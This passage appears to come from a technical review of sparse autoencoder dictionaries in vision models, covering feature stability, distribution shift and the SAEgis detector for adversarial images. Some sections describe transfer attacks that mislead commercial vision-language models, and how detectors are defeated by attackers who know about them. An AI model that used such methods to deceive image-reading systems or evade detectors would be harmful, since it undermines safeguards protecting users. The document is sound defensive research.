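A dictionary feature can disappear even without an adversarial attack. A second sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations with a different random seed may learn no similar feature. The original feature may then be an artifact of one training run, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is robust or brittle. A feature that reappears after retraining can still respond to something different in sketches, blurred photographs or pictures from a new source.

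### Agreement between training runs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained dictionaries on several vision models four times each, changing only the random seed, and measured how well the results agreed. Let $d_i$ and $d'_i$ be the entries of two dictionaries, all scaled to length 1. The order of the entries is arbitrary, so the measure searches for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$, with a sign $s_i=\pm1$ for each pair, that makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

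$$\text{Stability}(D,D') = \max_{\pi,\,s}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\big(d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

A score of 1 means that both runs found the same directions. The table below compares four of the methods on DINOv2, with 2,000 features of which about 200 were active at a time. The last column gives the stable rank, which is low when many entries share a direction.

| Method | Agreement between runs | Variance explained | Stable rank |
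|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder | 0.710 | 83.9% | 86.8 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.542 | 89.5% | 141.6 |
| Convex NMF, an older factorization method | 0.933 | 55.5% | 6.65 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% | 5.89 |

A score near 0.5 could mean that about half the concepts return in a second run and the rest are new, as Fel and colleagues interpret it. But an average of 0.54 would also result if every feature were matched to one 57 degrees away, in which case no feature would return intact. In one example, the best match in another run for the second most important "rabbit" feature had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

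The archetypal autoencoder in the last row gains its stability by tying the dictionary to the data. An ordinary dictionary entry can point anywhere in activation space, including directions that no real image produces, and different seeds can lead it to different places. An archetypal entry has to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activation vectors would be too expensive, so Fel and colleagues first grouped them into 32,000 clusters. If the rows of $C$ are the cluster centers, the dictionary is

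$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where every row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. The term $\Lambda$ lets each entry move a small, limited distance away from the average, which is what makes this version "relaxed". Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $C$ alone. Agreement rose from 0.54 to 0.93 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

Some of that gain may come from how the runs start and how the score works. In the paper's code sketch, each entry begins as one of the cluster centers, so runs that share their centers also share a starting dictionary. The archetypal dictionary also has a lower stable rank than TopK, with about 17% of its entries' total squared length along a single direction, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Entries that share a large component resemble each other, so even wrong pairs score fairly well. This probably doesn't explain a score as high as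 0.93, but scoring randomly paired entries would show how much the shared component contributes.

A second test suggests that the archetypal features are also more accurate. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects from a known set, ran them through DINOv2, and checked whether any single dictionary feature could be used to detect a given object. The best features of a TopK autoencoder were right 81% of the time, compared with 94% for the relaxed archetypal one. The 81% is less impressive than it sounds because the sets had between 9 and 20 objects, and with 20 objects and four per collage, always answering "absent" is right 80% of the time.

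### Why two runs can disagree

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) name three properties of sparse autoencoders that prevent the data from determining a single solution. One is that ReLU and TopK allow only positive activations. If the model uses both the positive and negative ends of a direction, the dictionary needs two opposite entries for it, which wastes capacity and takes the autoencoder outside the settings that classical dictionary learning theory covers.

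Another is that dictionary entries may be too similar. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and that two features may be active at once. The activation vector $(1.4, 1.4)$ then has two exact descriptions:

$$1.4\,(1,0) + 1.4\,(0,1) \;=\; (0.8,0.6) + (0.6,0.8).$$

Two sparse codes of the same input can reconstruct it equally well without sharing any active features. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate while activating different features on a nonzero share of inputs. Even if retraining recovers the same dictionary, the new encoder may therefore activate different features on the same image.

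Ambiguity of this kind goes away if every small group of entries is nearly at right angles. The formal condition, the restricted isometry property, requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sparse $z$, with a small $\delta$. Nobody can check all the possible groups in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations of features that occur in the data, and add a training penalty that encourages it.

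The third property is the simple encoder, which can miss the best sparse code because it makes only one pass. The proposed replacement repeats a similar step five times, correcting its output as it goes.

The team added these changes one after another to DINOv2 autoencoders that had 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. After pairing the features of two runs, they measured the Jaccard similarity between the sets of features each run activated on the same input. They did this once with each autoencoder's own encoder and once with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a sparse code by adding one feature at a time.

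| Autoencoder for DINOv2 | Agreement of dictionaries | Agreement of active features, encoder | Agreement of active features, search | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.217 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.235 |
| Also penalizes similar entries | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.237 |
| Also uses the five-step encoder | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.191 |

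With 40 active features, a Jaccard similarity of 0.519 means that two runs share about 27 of them. The best variant raises this to about 30. The five-step encoder reconstructs the activations most accurately, but its runs share the fewest features, about 21, so low reconstruction error is a poor guide to stability. On artificial data with a known dictionary, the same encoder was almost perfectly stable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that on real activations its training runs get stuck in different solutions.

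The results in the search column complicate the earlier proposal to check for misread attacks by replacing the encoder with sparse coding. On DINOv2, the search agreed less between runs than the encoder did, even on ordinary images. If a result changes after the replacement, the cause could be ambiguity in the dictionary rather than an error by the encoder.

Plain TopK scores 0.84 here but 0.54 in the archetypal study, although both studies used DINOv2 and ImageNet. One set of autoencoders had 40 active features and the other about 200, and Nelson and colleagues found that stability depended heavily on training details, such as how the encoder is initialized. So neither number describes sparse autoencoders in general. Even with the better result, about a third of the features active on an image could be different in another run. An attack that flips one feature is therefore evidence about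 the vision model only if similar features also flip in other dictionaries.

### Dictionaries on distant data

A dictionary that every training run reproduces is still fitted to one set of images. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy on its data, and uses them to test when a dictionary no longer fits. The conditions apply to dictionary learning with an $\ell_1$ penalty and non-negative activations.

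For a pair of features $d$ and $e$, let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions, let $z_e$ be the activation of $e$, and let $\mu_e$ be its average. If $e$ is sometimes at zero, the condition is that $-\cos\theta$ lies between the lowest and highest values of

$$\frac{z_e-\mu_e}{\mu_e}$$

on the inputs where $d$ is off. Independent sparse features pass easily. While $d$ is off, $e$ is sometimes zero, which gives −1, and sometimes more than twice its average, which gives more than 1, so every angle is allowed. But suppose $d$ stands for dogs and $e$ for Labradors. Whenever the dog feature is off, the Labrador feature is off as well, so the only value is −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two features identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a feature that fires only when another one does. It has to split "dog" into breeds, or make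 the dog feature stay silent for Labradors.

Dorrell tested this on an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, a language model. None of about 14 million pairs of features broke the condition on the web text used for training or on English Wikipedia. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. They also appeared when the dictionary was applied to other layers of the model, and increased with distance from the original layer. One feature that responded to islands and beaches in web text fired on nested indentation in code, but only when a second feature for stray spaces was also active.

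That example is the text version of a concept label that fails on new images. The label was accurate on the data it came from, and no attacker was involved. The test's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so passing it is weaker evidence than failing it. The derivation doesn't depend on language, so one could run the same check on an ImageNet dictionary, using sketches or medical scans as the new data.

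In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to repair a dictionary instead of retraining it. They argue that new data makes a model use different directions. To find these, they compute the matrix $M=\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ over the activations $v$ and keep its leading eigenvectors, the directions with the most energy. They measure how far the dictionary's main directions lie from those of the new data, and prove that this distance controls how much of the new activations is unavoidably lost when they are projected onto the dictionary's directions.

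The method first rotates the dictionary onto the new directions, choosing the rotation that changes its entries least. It then refits the decoder by linear regression, using about 2,000 unlabeled activations. On prompts designed to make GPT-2 Small hallucinate, replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed the prediction loss by 0.041 before the repair and 0.002 after it. The rotation is not enough by itself. In a related kind of dictionary, which predicts a layer's output from its input, rotation alone closed the measured distance completely but reduced the effect of removing the 32 most important features, from 0.74 to 0.44. Adding the regression step raised the effect to 0.96.

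The repair doesn't change the encoder, so the same features fire at the same strengths. If a feature labelled "beaches" fires on indentation, it will keep doing so, and the refitted decoder will give it a direction that suits indentation. This improves the reconstruction, but the label is still wrong. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that unchanged activations don't guarantee an unchanged meaning. They tested a toy network and three language models, but no vision models.

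New data can also change which features fire together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap between two directions has no effect as long as the features are never active at the same time. They define the effective interference between features $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i\cdot d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij},$$

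where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations on those inputs. In autoencoders for the language model Pythia-160M, total overlap between directions rose during training while effective interference fell from its peak. Training mostly separated the features that fire together and left the others overlapping. Autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits showed similar patterns of interference.

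Suppose two features have directions with a cosine of 0.5, and they are active together on one training image in a thousand, each with an activation of 2. Their effective interference is only $0.5\times0.001\times4 = 0.002$. If they fire together on half the images in a new dataset, it rises to 1, although neither direction has changed. Whenever both are active, however rarely, a dot product with one feature's direction includes a false signal of $0.5\times2=1$ from the other. A low average over ordinary data therefore doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker can look for a change to the image that activates both features.

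### Fine-tuning on blurred and noisy images

Blur and noise are a milder test than a new dataset because the subject of the photograph stays the same. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise added. They call this adversarial training, but they did not search for the worst change to each image, which adversarial training in the sense of Mądry and colleagues requires.

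On new blurred photographs, the original model was right 64.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on the three levels of blur raised this to 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3%, with the strongest blur helping most. Fine-tuning on blur did not improve accuracy on noisy images, nor did fine-tuning on noise help with blurred ones. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

To see whether the features had become more stable, Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the next-to-last layer of each model. They used cosine similarity to compare the feature activations of each image patch with those of its blurred copy. The distribution of similarities was nearly identical for the original model and the one tuned on the strongest blur, both with ReLU autoencoders and with a variant of TopK. They concluded that the gain in accuracy may not depend on fundamental changes in what the model represents.

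One plausible explanation is that blur disturbs the features as much as before, but the fine-tuned model uses the remaining ones better. This could happen in the last layer or the final classifier, which both come after the autoencoder. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned models also reached the correct class in an earlier layer. The similarity measure could have missed changes in earlier layers. It weights all features equally, so a few that matter for the class could become more stable without visibly shifting the distribution. It also includes every patch, even background unrelated to the label.

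The dictionaries were trained on both clean and corrupted images. This reduces the risk that they failed because the input was unfamiliar, but it also allows some features to represent blur itself. Such a feature would lower the similarity between a photograph and its blurred copy in any model that can distinguish the two, even one that classifies both correctly.

### Fine-tuning that keeps the same features

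Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, use a dictionary to control fine-tuning, which is known to make models less robust in some cases. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 68.3% to 81.3%, but accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes, fell from 77.7% to 71.3%.

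A dictionary trained on the original CLIP reconstructed the fine-tuned model's activations less accurately than a constant guess would have, and only 19% of the originally active features were still active. Morelli and colleagues describe this as the loss of about 80% of CLIP's concepts, but that count is hard to trust when the dictionary fits so poorly. If fine-tuning had only rotated the activations, every concept would have survived and the old dictionary would still have stopped working. Rotation can't be the full explanation, though, because a similarity measure that ignores rotations also fell, from 1 to 0.40.

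Their method, SAE-FT, prevents the problem by adding a penalty during fine-tuning. For each image, let $r^0$ and $r$ be the vectors produced by the original and the fine-tuned encoder, and let $s^0$ and $s$ be the corresponding activations of $p$ dictionary features. The penalty is

$$\lambda_1\,\big\lVert (r-r^0) - W_{\text{dec}}(s-s^0)\big\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k\,:\,s^0_k=0} |s_k|.$$

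The first term discourages changes that the dictionary can't express. The second discourages activating features that were inactive on the same image before fine-tuning. Because a TopK autoencoder always has the same number of active features, preventing new features from activating also keeps the old ones active. The model can still make existing features stronger or weaker. In one example, the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. SAE-FT kept the features for both but reversed their order of strength, which corrected the answer.

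| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet | Average of four shifted datasets | Original features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% |
| Plain $\ell_2$ penalty on $r-r^0$ | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from staying close to the original vectors, which the plain penalty achieves without a dictionary. SAE-FT kept more of the features but gained only 0.1 points on the shifted datasets, about as much as the results varied between training runs. It scored 38.1 on photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, compared with 34.7 for the plain penalty, though its own runs varied by 1.6. The two were equal on satellite images.

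The same dictionary is used both to compute the penalty and to count the features kept, so the 78% may be somewhat too high. Counting the kept features with a dictionary trained from a different random seed would be a fairer check.

### Classifying from dictionary features

If dictionary features capture what an object is, and not incidental details of the training photographs, a classifier that uses them should work better on new kinds of image. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. Using ordinary ImageNet photographs, they trained one linear classifier on a model's original output and another on the activations of an autoencoder with eight times as many features. They then tested both classifiers on new photographs of the same classes (ImageNet-V2), pencil sketches, ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-A, a set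 of unaltered photographs chosen because standard ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong.

| Input to the classifier | ImageNet | V2 | Sketches | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2% | 75.0% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| DINOv2 dictionary | 83.8% | 75.5% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 66.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 70.2% | 53.5% | 42.1% | 57.5% |
| CLIP dictionary | 81.9% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 55.8% |
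| ResNet | 80.1% | 68.6% | 28.8% | 5.0% | 27.3% |
| ResNet dictionary | 78.3% | 66.4% | 25.4% | 2.6% | 23.2% |

Olson and colleagues' results don't support a general claim that the dictionary features generalize better than the original output, although their paper draws that conclusion. The DINOv2 dictionary does better than the original output on three of the four shifted datasets but loses nearly 9 points on ImageNet-R, so its average falls from 67.6% to 66.7%. The CLIP average also falls slightly, and the ResNet dictionary does worse on every dataset.

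The loss on ImageNet-R is consistent with how dictionaries behave on data far from their training set. The autoencoders were trained only on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, so an encoder may activate the wrong features on a painting or omit content that the dictionary has no feature for. But the same dictionary helped with pencil sketches, which are hardly closer to photographs. Measuring reconstruction error separately on the two sets would show whether a poor fit explains the difference. Classifier accuracy is also weak evidence about single features, since thousands of features can compensate for some that have changed meaning.

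### Robustness to natural change and to attack

A model can also resist attacks and still do badly on difficult natural images. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) compared standard CLIP models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on attacked images. The attack-trained models reached 34.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading written labels, both lower than standard CLIP. The comparison covers six attack-trained models and three standard ones from OpenAI, so differences in model size could contribute to the gap.

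Jia and colleagues also examined the models with a sparse autoencoder. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, most activity came from strong features that responded to many classes. On the difficult datasets, a larger share of the active features fired rarely and for only a few classes. They suggest that difficult images activate specialized features that are normally inactive, and that these features then cause wrong predictions. But the difficult datasets have fewer classes. ImageNet has 1,000, ImageNet-A has 200, and a set of generated animal pictures has only 10. Features were bound to look more specialized on these sets because they had fewer classes to respond to. Restricting the ImageNet photographs to the same classes would remove this effect.

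Natural robustness doesn't guarantee resistance to attack either. As with the diffuse pixel weights, the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel, while an attacker follows the gradient to choose changes whose effects add up. In a 224 by 224 color image, which has 150,528 values, a small attack typically moves a feature about $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 390, times as far as noise of the same $\ell_2$ length. Even noise 100 times as long as the attack would typically move it only about a quarter as far, if the gradient stayed constant over that distance. Blur is less random than noise, but it doesn't follow the gradient either.

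Morelli and colleagues found that CLIP correctly classified 77.7% of the artworks in ImageNet-R without any training on that task. But Stevinson and colleagues collected 10,000 successful attacks on a similar CLIP encoder, using changes of only about 5 steps per color value.

Stability under attack doesn't carry over to natural change because a new photograph or drawing differs from the original image by far more than any attack is allowed to change it. Adversarial training might produce a wheel feature that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel can switch off, but that feature could still fail to respond to a wheel in a pencil sketch.

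## Detecting adversarial images by counting active features

A dictionary feature that changes under attack can still be useful, because the change may reveal the attack. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* describes SAEgis, a detector from May 2026 that uses such changes to protect vision-language models, which answer text prompts about images. SAEgis counts the active features from a selected list and flags an image if the count is too high.

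### Attacks on commercial models

The weights of GPT, Claude and Gemini are private, so an attacker can't compute gradients for these models. Attackers usually get around this by attacking public image encoders, such as CLIP. The attacker picks a target picture and changes a source picture until both produce similar activations in several encoders, then sends the changed picture to the commercial model. In an example from *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an attack on a vision encoder made a model describe a military tank as an ambulance.

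The SAEgis paper cites attack success rates of nearly 100% on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's newer models resist better but are still vulnerable. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested 100 pairs of images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. In results from October 2026, their attack succeeded on 60% of pairs for GPT-6 Astra, 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 95% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures are rough, since the paper gives 76% for GPT-6 Luna in one comparison and 58% in another with apparently the same settings. Smaller changes worked less often on the three GPT-6 models, with success rates of 44% to 51% at 8/255 and at most 20% at 4/255.

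Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with 1,000 pairs per model, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. In August 2026, their attack succeeded an average of 66.7% of the time on five commercial models, ranging from 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. They also tried to clean the images before giving them to the model, with methods such as JPEG compression, median filtering and trained networks. On six older commercial models, cleaning lowered the average success rate only from 85.5% to 68.8%.

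Another language model decides whether each attack worked by comparing the descriptions of the attacked image and the target. Jia, Qin and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports results at a stricter cutoff of 0.8, where its own attack succeeded on 17.7% of images for GPT-5.4 and 30.7% for Claude 4.7. The higher rates at the 0.5 cutoff probably include many descriptions that match the target only in part, though a partial match can still be a wrong description of the original image.

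### How SAEgis counts features

SAEgis is built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. The model's vision encoder turns an image into a set of vectors, called image tokens. A projection layer converts these for the language model, which writes the answer. The team trained TopK autoencoders at nine places in the model. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, 64 of which are active on any given token. Training used 500,000 samples from FineVision, a public dataset, and its only objective was accurate reconstruction.

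To find features that respond to attacks, the team ran 800 clean and 100 attacked images through the model. Let $a_{i,t}(x)$ be the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$ of image $x$, and let $n_i(x)$ be the number of tokens on which the feature is active. The feature's score on the image is

$$\text{score}_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x)\cdot\log\big(1+n_i(x)\big).$$

It rises with the feature's strongest activation and, more slowly, with the area of the image it covers. The attack score is a difference of means:

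$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attacked}}\left[\text{score}_i(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[\text{score}_i(x)\right].$$

The 256 features with the highest $s_i$ form the list $S$. For a new image with a set of tokens $T$, SAEgis computes the average number of listed features active per token:

$$N(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{1}\left[a_{i,t}(x)>0\right].$$

The detector flags an image $x$ if $N(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The developers set $\tau$ at the 98th percentile of $N$ on another 100 clean images, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 2%. Setting the threshold this way requires no attacked images, which is practical because operators rarely know what attacks to expect.

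Suppose an invented image has only four tokens, and two features respond to it as follows.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A, clean | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Feature A, attacked | 1.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.77 |
| Feature B, clean | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.30 |
| Feature B, attacked | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 3.08 |

Under attack, feature A peaks at 2.0 and is active on three tokens, so its score is $2.0\times\ln 4\approx 2.77$. If these scores were typical of each group, the attack scores would be about 2.4 for A and about −0.2 for B. Only A would go on the list, even though B is the stronger feature.

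Suppose the list has three features instead of 256. On the attacked image, two of them are active on token 1, one on token 2, three on token 3 and two on token 4, so $N = 8/4 = 2$. On the clean version, one is active on token 1 and one on token 3, so $N = 2/4 = 0.5$. With a threshold of 1.25, SAEgis flags the attacked image and passes the clean one.

The count treats an activation of 0.01 the same as an activation of 5, although the selection step used activation strength. Averaging over tokens can also hide a local attack. If all three features were active on only one token, $N$ would be 0.75, and the image would pass. Local attacks are a practical concern, and *Detect and Suppress* (2026) presents a defense against adversarial patches in robot models.

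PGD appeared to activate more features per token in the last stage of the ResNet-18. An attack can't do that here, so each listed feature it activates has to displace another feature. If the active features were drawn at random from the dictionary, $N$ would average $64\times256/32{,}768 = 0.5$.

Of the nine places in the model, the first vision block, the eleventh vision block and the projection layer worked best. The basic version of SAEgis uses only the projection layer, while the ensemble version averages $N$ over all three, with a separate list for each. The developers chose these layers in a test that used one dataset for selection, another for evaluation and one kind of attack. The main results include the same combination of datasets and attack, so they may slightly overstate how well SAEgis works.

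### Results on new datasets and new attacks

The tests covered two sets of ordinary images (NIPS17 and LLaVA), a set of medical images, and three attacks (SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack). Recall is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, precision is the share of flagged images that were attacked, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Each test set had 100 clean and 100 attacked images, so one attacked image changes recall by one point, and a detector that flags every image has an F1 of 66.7.

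The developers compared SAEgis with two other detectors. Their dense baseline uses the model's activations directly. It averages them separately over clean and attacked images, then checks which average a new image's activations resemble more. PIP, an earlier method, prompts the model with an irrelevant question about the image and trains a classifier on the model's attention patterns.

| Detector | Same dataset, F1 | New dataset, precision | New dataset, recall | New dataset, F1 | New attack, change in F1 |
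|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, projection layer | 93.0 | 67.8 | 92.5 | 75.1 | −40.9 |
| Dense, ensemble | 98.0 | 71.4 | 99.9 | 82.2 | +0.4 |
| PIP | 95.0 | 96.8 | 70.4 | 79.4 | −4.7 |
| SAEgis, projection layer | 93.7 | 93.3 | 85.3 | 88.4 | −36.3 |
| SAEgis, ensemble | 97.3 | 93.1 | 96.2 | 94.4 | +0.1 |

The two ensembles did about equally well when the images for feature selection and testing came from the same dataset. SAEgis was clearly better on new datasets, where the dense ensemble still caught nearly every attack but also flagged many clean images. Based on the precision and recall of each test, we calculate that the dense ensemble flagged about 47% of the clean images on average and SAEgis about 8%, although both had a target of 2%. SAEgis did worst when the feature list and threshold came from medical images and the test used NIPS17 images with FOA-Attack, flagging 22 of the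 100 clean images.

An operator could reduce false alarms by setting a new threshold on clean images from the new source, which are usually easy to collect. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, tried this with several detectors for CLIP, moving them from ImageNet to other datasets. One detector, which estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy around an image, flagged 57% of clean satellite images with its old threshold. A new threshold cut this to 0.2%, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 84% to 29%. Another detector caught more attacks after the change, so it is unclear how much of the dense baseline's problem a new threshold would solve.

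The comparison also doesn't show that detectors need sparse features to work on new datasets. VoteAlign combines three small networks and a linear classifier, all of which take CLIP's activations directly as input. On food, texture and satellite images, it detected every successful attack and flagged at most 0.25% of clean images, even with its ImageNet threshold. VoteAlign trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, while SAEgis had 100 attacked images, and VoteAlign's task was to protect a classifier. Still, its results suggest that the dense baseline did badly because it was so simple, rather than because dense activations lack a signal that transfers.

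To test SAEgis on new attacks, the developers selected features with SSA-CWA and tested them on the other two attacks. The projection-layer version caught only 28 to 58 of the 100 attacked images in each set, while the version using only the first vision block caught 83 to 98. The developers suggest that different attacks leave similar fine textures in an image but shift its overall representation in different ways. The selected features support this, since the lists for all three attacks had many features in common in the first vision block, but the SSA-CWA list shared less and less with the other two in later layers.

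However, M-Attack and FOA-Attack are closely related. They normally use the same three CLIP encoders, and their lists were almost identical in the first vision block. The experiment therefore tests transfer from SSA-CWA to one family of attacks rather than two independent ones.

The 2% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only 100 clean images, two of which were above the threshold. The true rate on similar images could easily be anywhere from 1% to 6%. Wan and Yang choose their threshold by a rule that keeps the true rate within the target with 95% confidence. For a 2% target, the rule needs at least 149 clean images, even if it sets the threshold at the highest value among them, because $0.98^n$ first falls below 0.05 at $n = 149$.

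Even if the false-positive rate really is 2%, that may be too high for a busy service. Suppose one image in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 images, a detector with 97% recall would correctly flag 97 and wrongly flag 1,998, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. VoteAlign used 50,000 clean images to set its threshold and wrongly flagged only 27 of another 100,000. It caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks with a budget of 3/255.

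### What the selected features respond to

The selected features carry a signal about attacks in general. Lists from ordinary and medical images overlapped substantially, and a list selected using only ten attacked images and the 800 clean images reached an F1 of about 80 on a different dataset. Recall became stable only with lists of at least 128 features, so the signal is spread over many features, much like the dense changes Rajaram and colleagues saw in LLaVA-Next.

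The autoencoder's reconstruction error, by contrast, barely differed between clean and attacked images. The dictionary can apparently reconstruct attacked activations about as well as clean ones, but it uses different features to do so, and as with the CLIP dictionaries, these may not be the right features.

An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations, without any attacked images, can still learn features that fire mainly under attack. A plausible explanation is that these features respond to something in ordinary images that attacks also produce, such as grain, dense texture or compression artifacts. The good results from the first vision block, which mostly registers textures and edges, fit this explanation. A simple check would be to look at the clean images that activate each feature most, but the SAEgis paper doesn't show them or label the features with concepts.

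The selection method makes it unlikely that most of the listed features represent the content of the attack's target. It averages over 100 attacked images, which favors features that become more active in nearly all of them. If each attack has a different target, a feature for bananas will become more active only when the target contains bananas.

For the same reason, we can't call the listed features brittle in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, who require a brittle feature to predict the label on clean images. A feature that responds to grain in pictures of both frogs and airplanes predicts neither class, even if an attacker can easily activate it. The detection results also don't show that these features cause the model's wrong answers. The features may just respond to the perturbation while the attack changes the answer through other features.

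They could also respond to unusual images of any kind. Olson and colleagues found that dictionary features in vision models can help recognize images unlike the training data. One SAEgis result is also consistent with this explanation. When the developers selected features using SSA-CWA on LLaVA images, the projection-layer version flagged 41 of the 100 clean medical images. But when they selected them using M-Attack, it flagged only one, so this explanation may fit some feature lists better than others.

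A useful control would test SAEgis on images that have random noise or heavy JPEG compression but haven't been attacked. If the listed features fired as often on those as on attacked images, they would be detecting disturbances in general, and the detector would raise many false alarms on poor-quality photographs. The developers don't report such a test.

### Attackers who know about the detector

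The attacks used to test SAEgis were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call such attacks zero-knowledge. They distinguish them from attacks by a perfect-knowledge attacker, who has the detector with all its parameters, and a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows how the detector works but doesn't have the trained version. They defeated all ten published detectors they tested by designing attacks for each one.

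One of the ten was a network trained to put adversarial images in an extra class. It caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored this class. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the network directly, every attack succeeded, and the average $\ell_2$ size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Another detector checked whether the network's answer stayed the same when parts of the network were randomly switched off. It still caught 60% of attacks when Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it, but after they changed the loss function, 98% of attacks succeeded. So a detector may survive one informed attack only because that attack was badly designed.

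In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that this problem was common. They broke thirteen published defenses whose inventors had already tested them against informed attackers, and concluded that such tests can't be automated because each defense needs an attack tuned to it.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect detectors to fail. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a system's detector passes all clean images, and the system either flags or correctly classifies any image within $\epsilon$ of a clean one. If an attacker moves a clean image $z$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to produce $x$, we can classify $x$ by searching all images within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector passes, then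 using the class the system assigns to that image. At least one such image exists, because $z$ is within that distance. Any image found this way is at most $\epsilon$ from $z$, so the system must classify it correctly.

The search would be far too slow to use in practice, but it can be used to check whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

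No published work appears to have tested SAEgis against an attacker who knows about it. Wan and Yang cite SAEgis but don't include it in their comparison, and the attacks on their own detector target only the CLIP classifier.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) did test informed attacks, but on a detector without an autoencoder. The detector uses how well an image matches 70 general text prompts, such as prompts about animals or vehicles. The paper reports ROC-AUC, the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher detection score than a random clean one, where guessing gives 50%. With the same type of CLIP encoder and the same three attacks, the average was about 99% on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another small image dataset, when the attacker ignored the detector, and 79.3% and 83.8%, respectively, when the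 attacker took it into account. The two protocols differ in other ways, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole drop. In the informed test, four older types of detector had averages between 65% and 75%.

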